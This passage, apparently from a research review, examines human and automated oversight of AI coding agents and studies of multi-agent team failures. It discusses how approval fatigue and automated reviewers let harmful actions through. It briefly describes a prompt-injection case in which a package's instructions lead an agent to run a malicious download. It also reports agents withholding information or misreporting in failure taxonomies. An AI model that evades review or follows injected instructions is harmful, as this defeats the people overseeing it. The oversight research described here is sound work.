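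In other tasks, the fault made the checks fail visibly. Participants who met a silent fault right after one of these tasks caught it 12 times out of 24, but only once out of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are very small, but if the result holds up, a shop that plants one false refund a week would keep its clerks alert for only about one refund after each planted one.

Older research on automation gives reasons to expect this. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", the argument that people who only supervise a machine lose the experience they need when it fails. Later work found that reliable automation makes people complacent, so they check it less. A clerk who reviews a refund agent that is right 99% of the time gets very little practice at spotting bad refunds and has very little reason to look for them.

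### Why people approve

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them, so they evidently read plans and are willing to say no. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch harm.

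A permission prompt often shows only a command, without explaining what the agent intends as a plan does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information; a few reports involved both. It gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine although the script may contain anything. The shop's clerk would have the same trouble with a prompt that read "pay 48000", because the payment system counts in cents.

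An automated reviewer can be fooled in the same way. Willison describes a software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The download tool is malicious, but the command looks ordinary, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against this attack.

Habit also affects human review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared the first and last tenths of each person's reviews of code changes proposed by agents, and found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Easier work and a general loosening of standards don't explain the rise well, because the changes hadn't become smaller, the calendar date explained little, and approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Some of the rise may still be justified, since a reviewer who has worked with an agent for months may have learned which tasks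 to give it.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the rest was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents.

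These are self-reports from volunteers, and people may be more open about their habits once they know the risks. Developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without looking.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, drew on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners to argue that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. This is a serious problem for schemes that promote an agent when people stop correcting it. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its refunds wrong, and the clerk reviewing them has the same 13.6% catch rate as Anthropic's testers. The clerk will correct only 2.7% of all refunds, so the agent would be eligible for promotion under a 5% limit on corrections.

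### From approving to interrupting

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Comparing auto mode with an attentive human approver is irrelevant to those sessions, because they had no approver.

People gradually rely less on manual approval as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over that range, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

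Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the average rates of automatic approval and interruption could both rise with experience even if the users who stopped approving actions aren't the ones watching. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work right. Of the five common reasons Anthropic lists, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm isn't on the list. Similarly, 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues asked had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive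 command.

A person monitoring an agent also has to be quick. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports around ten actions per user message, which leaves a few seconds for each action. A clerk watching the refund agent could stop it after the third strange payment, but she would probably be too late to stop the first.

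### Harm in flagged sessions

The closest thing to a comparison of real outcomes uses sessions from May to June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

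Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in all sessions. Suppose the software flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode is worse whenever the software flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen if the software flags dangerous attempts that the reviewer then blocks. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions behind the percentages.

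Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, more damage to live systems will occur in manual sessions even when manual approval is the safer method for that work. Anthropic did not assign modes at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reviewer from that of the work. Sessions in auto mode may also contain more actions, which would bias the comparison against auto mode.

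### Help with long tasks

People's contribution is more visible on long tasks. OpenAI estimates reported by TechRadar show that agents finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

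This suggests that agents often need human help to finish long jobs, which is different from needing people to prevent harm. The estimates also don't show how many of the other tasks succeeded with help, or how much help they took. Answering one question and rewriting half the code would both count as intervention.

People seem to contribute knowledge of the problem. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. When sessions ran into trouble, expert users reached a verified success in 15% of them and novices in 4%. Novices gave up in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, but a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. It may therefore have rated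 some users as experts because they corrected the agent and rescued the session.

A clerk who knows that one brand of kettle always cracks at the handle could help the refund agent by telling it what to look for, perhaps even before it has proposed any action.

### Review capacity

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied one company during a "2x" productivity mandate. The share of code changes that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers didn't get any faster, and the company kept up with the volume by letting more changes skip human review.

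The shortage in that company appeared mainly as work that nobody read, and the reviews that did take place were not obviously careless. Changes written with AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues allowed for their larger size.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI projects of 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI, and that rate held steady. The rate for changes made with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from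 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so they can't fully explain why this group's rate is low.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a budget and considers how to allocate it. If the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, a clerk who spends ten seconds reviewing each one needs 2.8 hours. An automated reviewer with the error rates from Anthropic's internal tests would refuse about five actions a day. If the clerk reviewed only those, she could spend half an hour on each in the same 2.8 hours, which would give her time to look up the order and phone the customer.

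Under this arrangement, however, the clerk never sees the harmful actions that the reviewer allows. People may also disagree about which actions deserve her time. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement scored 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Any measured "miss rate", for people or for software, therefore depends partly on whose judgment the researchers treated as correct.

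### Careful review of a few actions

The evidence is strongest against having a person approve each action in a long stream while busy with something else. Anthropic's experiment is the best test of this arrangement, and although Anthropic has a stake in the result, the survey and the study of habituation support the same conclusion. A company that replaces this kind of approval with a good automated reviewer probably loses little protection against obviously dangerous commands. It is still unclear whether the company loses any protection on ambiguous requests, where knowing what the user meant matters most.

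Planning and correction help agents finish their work, and people evidently do both. None of these studies measured how much harm planning and correction prevent. The harm prevented by live watching is also unmeasured, because the usage data include the number of interruptions but not what would have happened without them.

Expert review of a few consequential actions remains untested, but Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, and some customers already work this way. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work, he reads each review before it goes out. *Looks Fine to Me* gives partial support for relying on experts, since its advanced programmers caught more than anyone else but still missed 43% of the silent faults.

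A useful experiment would test people on harmful actions that the automated reviewer is known to allow. Anthropic's testers caught 6 of 116 such commands, or about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Researchers could mix a hundred of these harmful actions with legitimate ones and give them to people who know the system, a few at a time, with the relevant records and ten minutes for each action. The researchers would have to count how many harmful actions the experts caught and how many legitimate ones they refused.

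## Failures found in the records of agent teams

An expert who spends ten minutes checking one refund can still miss a mistake that arose between two agents. Researchers study such mistakes by reading the traces of multi-agent runs and labeling what went wrong.

### How researchers label a trace

The researchers give a team of agents a set of tasks with known answers and save a record of every message and action in each run. A person or a language model then reads each record and attaches all the labels that apply from a list, such as "ignored another agent's input". The label counts show which kinds of failure occur and in what proportions.

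These records can't show how often deployed teams fail, because researchers choose the tasks and often keep only the runs that ended badly. They also can't show whether a supervisor would have helped, since nobody was supervising.

The labels are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message, so the annotator has to judge from the content. Models that judged the same runs sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model that labeled 95 failed runs rated its confidence as high for only 38.

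Human reviewers miss failures too. *MASIF* (2026) used a model to look for hidden failures in 1,828 traces, and two people then checked a sample. Between them they found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five were spotted by both. With so little overlap, there are probably more failures that neither noticed.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the usual starting point. Expert annotators read about 150 traces without preset categories and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. A model then used these categories to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams: ChatDev, MetaGPT, Magentic-One, OpenManus, AG2, AppWorld and HyperAgent. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, and their tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general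 assistance.

| Group | Share of all labels | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
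| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking it partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

These percentages are shares of failure labels, not of runs. A run in which the agents repeat steps and then skip the final check adds one label to each of two groups. The 23.5% therefore doesn't mean that better checking would fix 23.5% of failed runs, because many of those runs had other faults as well. Some successful runs also carry failure labels.

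The shares have also changed between versions of the paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the older ones (41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%), which came from about 200 traces. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes a worse mistake. It cites Cemri and colleagues for the claim that multi-agent systems fail "in production" 41% to 87% of the time, but those rates come from benchmarks.

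Annotators can agree often simply because most labels don't apply to most traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The human annotators reached a κ of 0.88, which is high, though they had worked out the definitions together. The model agreed with the experts on 94% of judgments, for a κ of 0.77. These two figures imply that chance would have produced about 74% agreement. If the 94% applies to each of the 14 yes-or-no labels, the model gets almost one label wrong per trace on average. That is accurate enough to describe the 1,642 traces as a group, but not to determine what went wrong in a particular trace.

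Two kinds of failure hardly appear in this collection because of how the teams were built. One is a type of error that arises when agents use shared records at the same time. It could let two copies of the refund agent overspend a daily limit. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of the traces for this error and found no cases. The traces mostly record conversations, in which the error can't occur.

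The teams also shared a workspace and worked for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep private information, and lists failures unlike any of the 14. If the courier company owned the courier agent, the agent might do what the company wanted and still fail the shop.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger study of a narrower activity. Teams of three, five or seven agents debated questions in medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects, or wrote short programs. Each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own, usually for at most five rounds. If the team didn't agree, a moderator chose the final answer. In some runs, a supervisor asked questions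 and gave guidance. The agents ran on open-weight models, some very small.

Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers excluded the 332 of these that had only one round, then had a model label the other 3,211. On average, each labeled debate fell into 3.3 of the six broad categories, so the percentages add up to far more than 100%.

| Broad category | Failed debates with the label |
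|---|---|
| Recovery: the team didn't repair an error or keep a correction | 3,046 (94.9%) |
| Consensus: the team agreed or decided badly | 2,677 (83.4%) |
| Coordination: roles, moderation or procedure caused the failure or made it worse | 1,702 (53.0%) |
| Use of tools and evidence | 1,430 (44.5%) |
| Reasoning | 1,390 (43.3%) |
| Communication | 456 (14.2%) |

Within the coordination category, 1,379 debates (42.9%) are labelled "moderator or hierarchy failure". The label covers much more than bad choices by the agent in charge. It includes 856 debates in which the team never held a steady direction and 348 in which the moderator or supervisor asked the wrong questions or didn't insist on a check. Only 219 (6.8%) involved a bad final choice or summary when the agents had supplied something better.

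Teams failed to settle on an answer in 834 debates (26.0%), switching answers or splitting between them from round to round. More often, in 1,913 debates (59.6%), they agreed too early, without checking the answer.

In 494 debates (15.4%), the agents ignored a useful correction, contradiction, test result or warning. This count excludes some lost signals recorded under other labels, including 300 debates in which agents ignored or didn't share a tool's result. Another measure uses the agents' answers instead of a model's labels. On the six subjects other than programming, a correct minority was overruled in 13.5% of all debates. In 5.8%, the initial majority was wrong but a minority was correct, and the final answer was right. In teams of seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. A shop that adds agents hoping that one will notice a fraud also has to make sure that the others don't outvote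 it.

To validate the automatic labels, three people labeled each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched their combined judgment well, with F1 scores of 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed ones. The F1 score accounts for both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

It is less clear which of these errors cause a debate to fail. Pitre and colleagues also labeled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Premature agreement appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones from the same subjects, but the two groups were labeled differently. The model that labeled the successes wasn't told the outcome, while the instructions for labeling the failures presupposed that something had gone wrong. In a separate set of 304 debates, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect debate on each question and hid the outcomes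 during labeling. Premature agreement was about equally common in both groups. Matching the questions may explain part of the change, but hindsight in the first set of labels probably explains some of it too.

The agents' confidence also said little about whether they were right. On average, it rose by 10.5 points to 89 out of 100 in debates that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points to 93 in debates that ended with a right one. If a team called a clerk only when it reported low confidence, it would rarely call her.

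### Permissible steps, wrong result

In one trace from Cemri and colleagues, a team failed without any agent taking a forbidden step. A supervisor agent was working with a phone agent that had to log in to a service. The phone agent had learned the username format the service required but didn't tell the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login failed, the agents tried again with the same kind of username, and after several attempts the task failed.

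The supervisor was allowed to request a login, and the phone agent was allowed to attempt one. A permission that checks each attempt separately would not block any of them. A limit on failed logins would end the run sooner, but the task would still be unfinished. The phone agent's main error was failing to send a message, so there was no action for a permission to block.

An automated reviewer that can see the service's error messages might work out what was wrong. But the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex look for harm, and a failed login to the user's own account is harmless. A person watching might have stepped in after the second attempt, but we can't tell from the trace.

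This failure cost only time because the service rejected the login. The shop's return-label mix-up, in which the refund agent took a printed label as proof of a returned parcel, has the same structure but costs money. *EAIR* (2026), which audited 100 of the traces collected by Cemri and colleagues, found this pattern in several frameworks. One agent passes on something uncertain or incomplete, and the next treats it as an established fact. (The audit reported no problem in 71 of the 100 traces, which may reflect how much evidence it required for a finding.)

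A permission that depends on a fact from outside the conversation can catch the shop's version. For example, the payment system could refuse a refund for returned goods until the warehouse has scanned the parcel. The refund agent then couldn't pay too early, even if it misread a message. But somebody has to foresee the confusion and connect the payment system to the warehouse scanner. An ordinary $50 cap wouldn't prevent the early refund.

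The 14 kinds of failure can be sorted in the same way. The one that a tool permission can most directly stop is an agent acting outside its role (1.5% of the labels). A counter can stop an agent that repeats steps (15.7%). Software can keep a job open until a required test has run, which prevents some of the missing checks (8.2%). A permission usually has no action to block when an agent withholds information, ignores what it was told or doesn't ask a question (9.6% together).

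These percentages don't measure how useful permissions are, because the benchmarks gave agents few chances to do damage, and one forbidden payment can do more harm than a hundred repeated steps. In the debates, restricting the agents' actions would have made almost no difference, because their output was an answer. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. It places checks on the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents and the finished result. A monthly audit of refunds covers only the finished result.

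### Attempts at repair

Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. They first rewrote the role descriptions, for example to stop junior agents from ending discussions that a senior agent should close. The success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. They then changed the order of work so that a program went back for revision until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, up to a maximum number of rounds. This raised the rate to 40.6%.

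The percentages fit 8, 11 and 13 solved tasks out of 32. Even if the second repair gained five tasks and lost none, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in 16. The gains are plausible, but small enough that the experiment needs repeating, and the repaired team still failed more than half the tasks.

On mathematics problems, better prompts raised AG2's accuracy with GPT-4 from about 85% to 90%, while a new arrangement of agents, including one that checked the answer, added less than one percentage point. With GPT-4o, each change added nearly five points. A change that helps with one model may therefore do little with another.

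Pitre and colleagues compared team arrangements on the same questions, changing one factor at a time. Assigning roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy reduced switching between answers but not the number of wrong ones, and going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Letting agents retrieve documents helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

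On one of those sets, three-agent teams scored 39% with only the question, 71% with roles and 74% with tools. Most of the improvement with roles probably came from the supporting documents rather than the roles themselves, because those teams included an "evidence reader" that could see the documents.

Adding an adviser can also create new failures. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applied the 14 labels to more than 1,600 failed runs, agents consulted a stronger model. When agents fixing real software bugs didn't choose for themselves when to consult it, they often ignored its advice. This happened much less on customer-service tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from 27 papers on agent failures, finding that extra structure around a model doesn't reliably make it more dependable. Only two of those papers were mainly about coordination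 between agents, so the evidence mostly concerns single agents.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose designing coordination separately from the agents and from the information they can use. Their "coordination layer" specifies which agents exist, who may send messages to whom, who decides, when agents wait for one another, how the system combines their outputs, when work stops and what happens after a failure. In the shop, this layer would contain the rule that the refund agent waits for the warehouse agent. Developers could then change the rule without rewriting either agent, and test whether the change helped.

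To show how such a test might work, they arranged the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five ways and had each arrangement forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets, in which people bet on real events. Tools and the prompt template stayed the same, and web search was off. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and the score has three parts:

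Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is an error term here. It measures the gap between a forecast probability, say 70%, and how often the events given that probability happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for every arrangement. Two teams can therefore get the same score even if one is overconfident and the other gives nearly every event the same probability.

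The researchers predicted how each arrangement would do on these parts, and three of the five predictions were right about the direction. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Five arrangements make ten pairs, so the usual correction lowers the threshold for each from 5% to 0.5%, which is hard to meet with 100 markets. The arrangements also used different amounts of computing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present the study as a first trial of the method, and it gives no evidence yet that a separate coordination layer prevents failures. None of the five teams could take a harmful action.

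Another approach is to watch the team as a whole and intervene when a debate starts to go wrong. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict certain errors one round ahead from the pattern of answers and stated confidence, without using the text of the messages. It predicted 69% of cases of early agreement, and 60% of its warnings were right. When predicting whether a team would fail to resolve a disagreement, it was correct in 58% of debates, while never giving a warning would have been correct in 55%. The researchers didn't test whether acting on a warning, or passing it to a person, leads to more correct answers.

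## Controlled experiments on agent teams

The trace of a failed run shows what a team of agents did wrong, but not whether a single agent would have done better. To find out, researchers give the same tasks to different arrangements of agents, change one feature at a time and compare the results.

The experiments measure two kinds of success. Decision quality is whether the agents' joint answer is right, for example on whether the shop owes a customer a refund. Coordination is whether the agents' actions fit together. If the refund agent refunds a customer while another agent ships her a new kettle, each remedy is reasonable on its own, but the shop has paid twice.

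### One agent or several

A team of agents often has more information than a single agent, since each member may run its own searches and read its own documents. If the team does better, the extra information may be the reason. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a 2026 proof by Ao and others that when two arrangements differ in both structure and information, one can't tell from their results which difference mattered.

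In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of team structure by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same prompts, tools and total budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their answers without checking them. In a centralized team, a coordinating agent divides the work, checks the results and combines them. In a decentralized team, agents debate directly with one another. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

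| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% (centralized), +2% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The best result was a relative gain of 81%, from 34.9% to 63.1%, with a coordinator. Each combination was tested on 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks but only 20 on software bugs and command-line work, where the margin of error for a single combination is about 20 percentage points.

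Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about regulation while a second reads company filings and a third considers the effect on operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because the steps depend on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. In a centralized team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everybody could already see, and a third did the crafting. The first two contributed almost nothing, and their messages used up the budget. A shop might therefore let separate agents check a customer's photograph, order history and delivery record, but leave a chain of dependent steps to one agent.

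The average effect of using a team, across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, was −0.3%. Teams tended to help less where a single agent already did well, and Kim and colleagues put the dividing line at a success rate of about 45%. This is a rule of thumb, since single agents were well above the line on office tasks and decentralized teams still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues also treat the statistical term for the rule as only suggestive once they allow for having just six benchmarks.

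The budgets may also not have been equal. Centralized teams succeeded about as often on average as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had fewer than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, some of the gain in financial analysis may come from extra computing, and the losses on other tasks look worse.

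Two 2026 results also give little reason to expect a benefit from teams in general. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting trial found no reliable difference among its five arrangements. They also cite a paper by Xu and others, which is separate from the stress-testing study described earlier. It found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often match or beat teams at much lower cost.

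### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. This doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because single agents already failed more than half the tasks. The researchers estimated these figures from the text in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that failures between agents cause. For wrong answers, they use a simpler ratio:

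error amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The paper puts the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. The much larger trace figures did not significantly predict how well a team performed once the researchers controlled for other measures. A company that chose a centralized team expecting a quarter as many wrong answers would not see that reduction.

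A coordinator seems to catch some mistakes. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established at rates of 16% to 25%, depending on the conditions, compared with 8.3% in centralized teams. But communication also causes failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. These failures occurred at rates of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

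Like an automated reviewer, the coordinator checked other agents' work before the team used it. But it looked for wrong answers rather than harmful actions, so the experiment didn't measure how often it would miss a harmful action. The experiment also had no permission tiers or periodic evaluation to compare with the coordinator.

### Coding agents on the same program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination more directly, using 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software projects. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible, but they often require changes to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two copies and run the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if every test passes. For comparison, the researchers also had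 a single agent add both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

By these counts, pairs completed about 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper puts the gap at 30%, 41% or about 50% in different places, partly because one of its measures adjusts for difficulty. The 652 tasks combine only 199 features, so they provide less evidence than 652 unrelated tasks would. Still, every model did worse in pairs, and the difference was large for all but the weakest.

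Letting agents message each other did not improve their average success rate, which was 17.1% with the message tool and 17.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Messages did reduce the number of conflicting edits. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of other runs. But agents mostly discussed where to make changes rather than what the changes should do.

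In one case, two agents each had to add an option to a function that groups items in a list. One option determined whether the function treats "CA" and "ca" as different. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly planned to leave that option off by default, the second reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

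On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each new agent adds a feature that has to work. If agents succeeded independently, the result for pairs would imply an 83% success rate per agent, and a group of four would succeed 47% of the time. The actual rate of 30.0% suggests that coordination also became harder, although 46 tasks from three sets are a small sample.

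The best team size depends on what the researchers measure. In web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that web-development teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, though total token use kept rising as teams grew. This finding is about token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents build a better website than two.

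### Coordination without prior agreement

The coding agents could discuss their plans, but *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that have to work together without having agreed on anything beforehand. The shop could face this problem if its refund agent had to deal with a booking agent built by the courier company. The study used nine small games, each designed to isolate one difficulty.

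In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob's task is to say whether it is a cat or a dog, but a wall blocks his view. Alice can remove the wall for a 5-point penalty, signal to Bob by turning a light on or off with no penalty, or end the game. Bob then guesses or declines to guess. He and Alice share one score, and both know the rules.

| What happens | Joint score |
|---|---|
| Alice signals and Bob reads the signal as she meant it | 10 |
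| Alice signals and Bob reads it the opposite way | −10 |
| Alice signals and Bob declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Alice removes the wall and Bob names the animal | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

The light could work perfectly, but there are two equally good codes: "on" can mean cat or dog. If Bob guesses and has a probability q of using the same code as Alice, signaling earns on average

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

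This is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either code have a q of 0.5 and earn nothing on average, so Alice should pay to remove the wall.

In one run, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was better and that it couldn't be sure how Bob would read the light. It still chose "on" for cat, because 10 points are better than 5. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" naturally meant dog and didn't consider declining. Each plan was workable, but the two didn't match, so the pair lost 10 points.

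Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their signals contained no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the safe choice and removed the wall. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A shop therefore can't assume that a more capable model will coordinate better.

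GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. The researchers paired each model with a copy of itself in these tests to limit costs, so the failures didn't come from mixing different models. Telling an agent that its partner was a copy made results worse in Cat & Dog, where GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%. It apparently relied on its copy to settle on the same code for the light, but it turned the light on for both animals.

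Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a shared written principle to avoid any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite. Agents then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog, and failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principle was too cautious for games in which partners could have worked out a convention as they played. It also helped much less when agents wrote a complete strategy as a program before the game.

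The shop's problem is easier if it owns both agents, because it can decide in advance what each message means. For example, it can define "return complete" to mean that the warehouse has scanned the parcel. With an outside company's agent, the safer choice is to pay for a check of the warehouse record before refunding the customer, which is the equivalent of removing the wall.

### Groups of people and groups of models

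*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in a number game. In each round, 2 to 17 players each choose a number, trying to make the group's total match a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round, they all get the same feedback, either only the direction of the error ("too low") or also its size ("too low by 15"). The game ends when the total is right or after 15 rounds.

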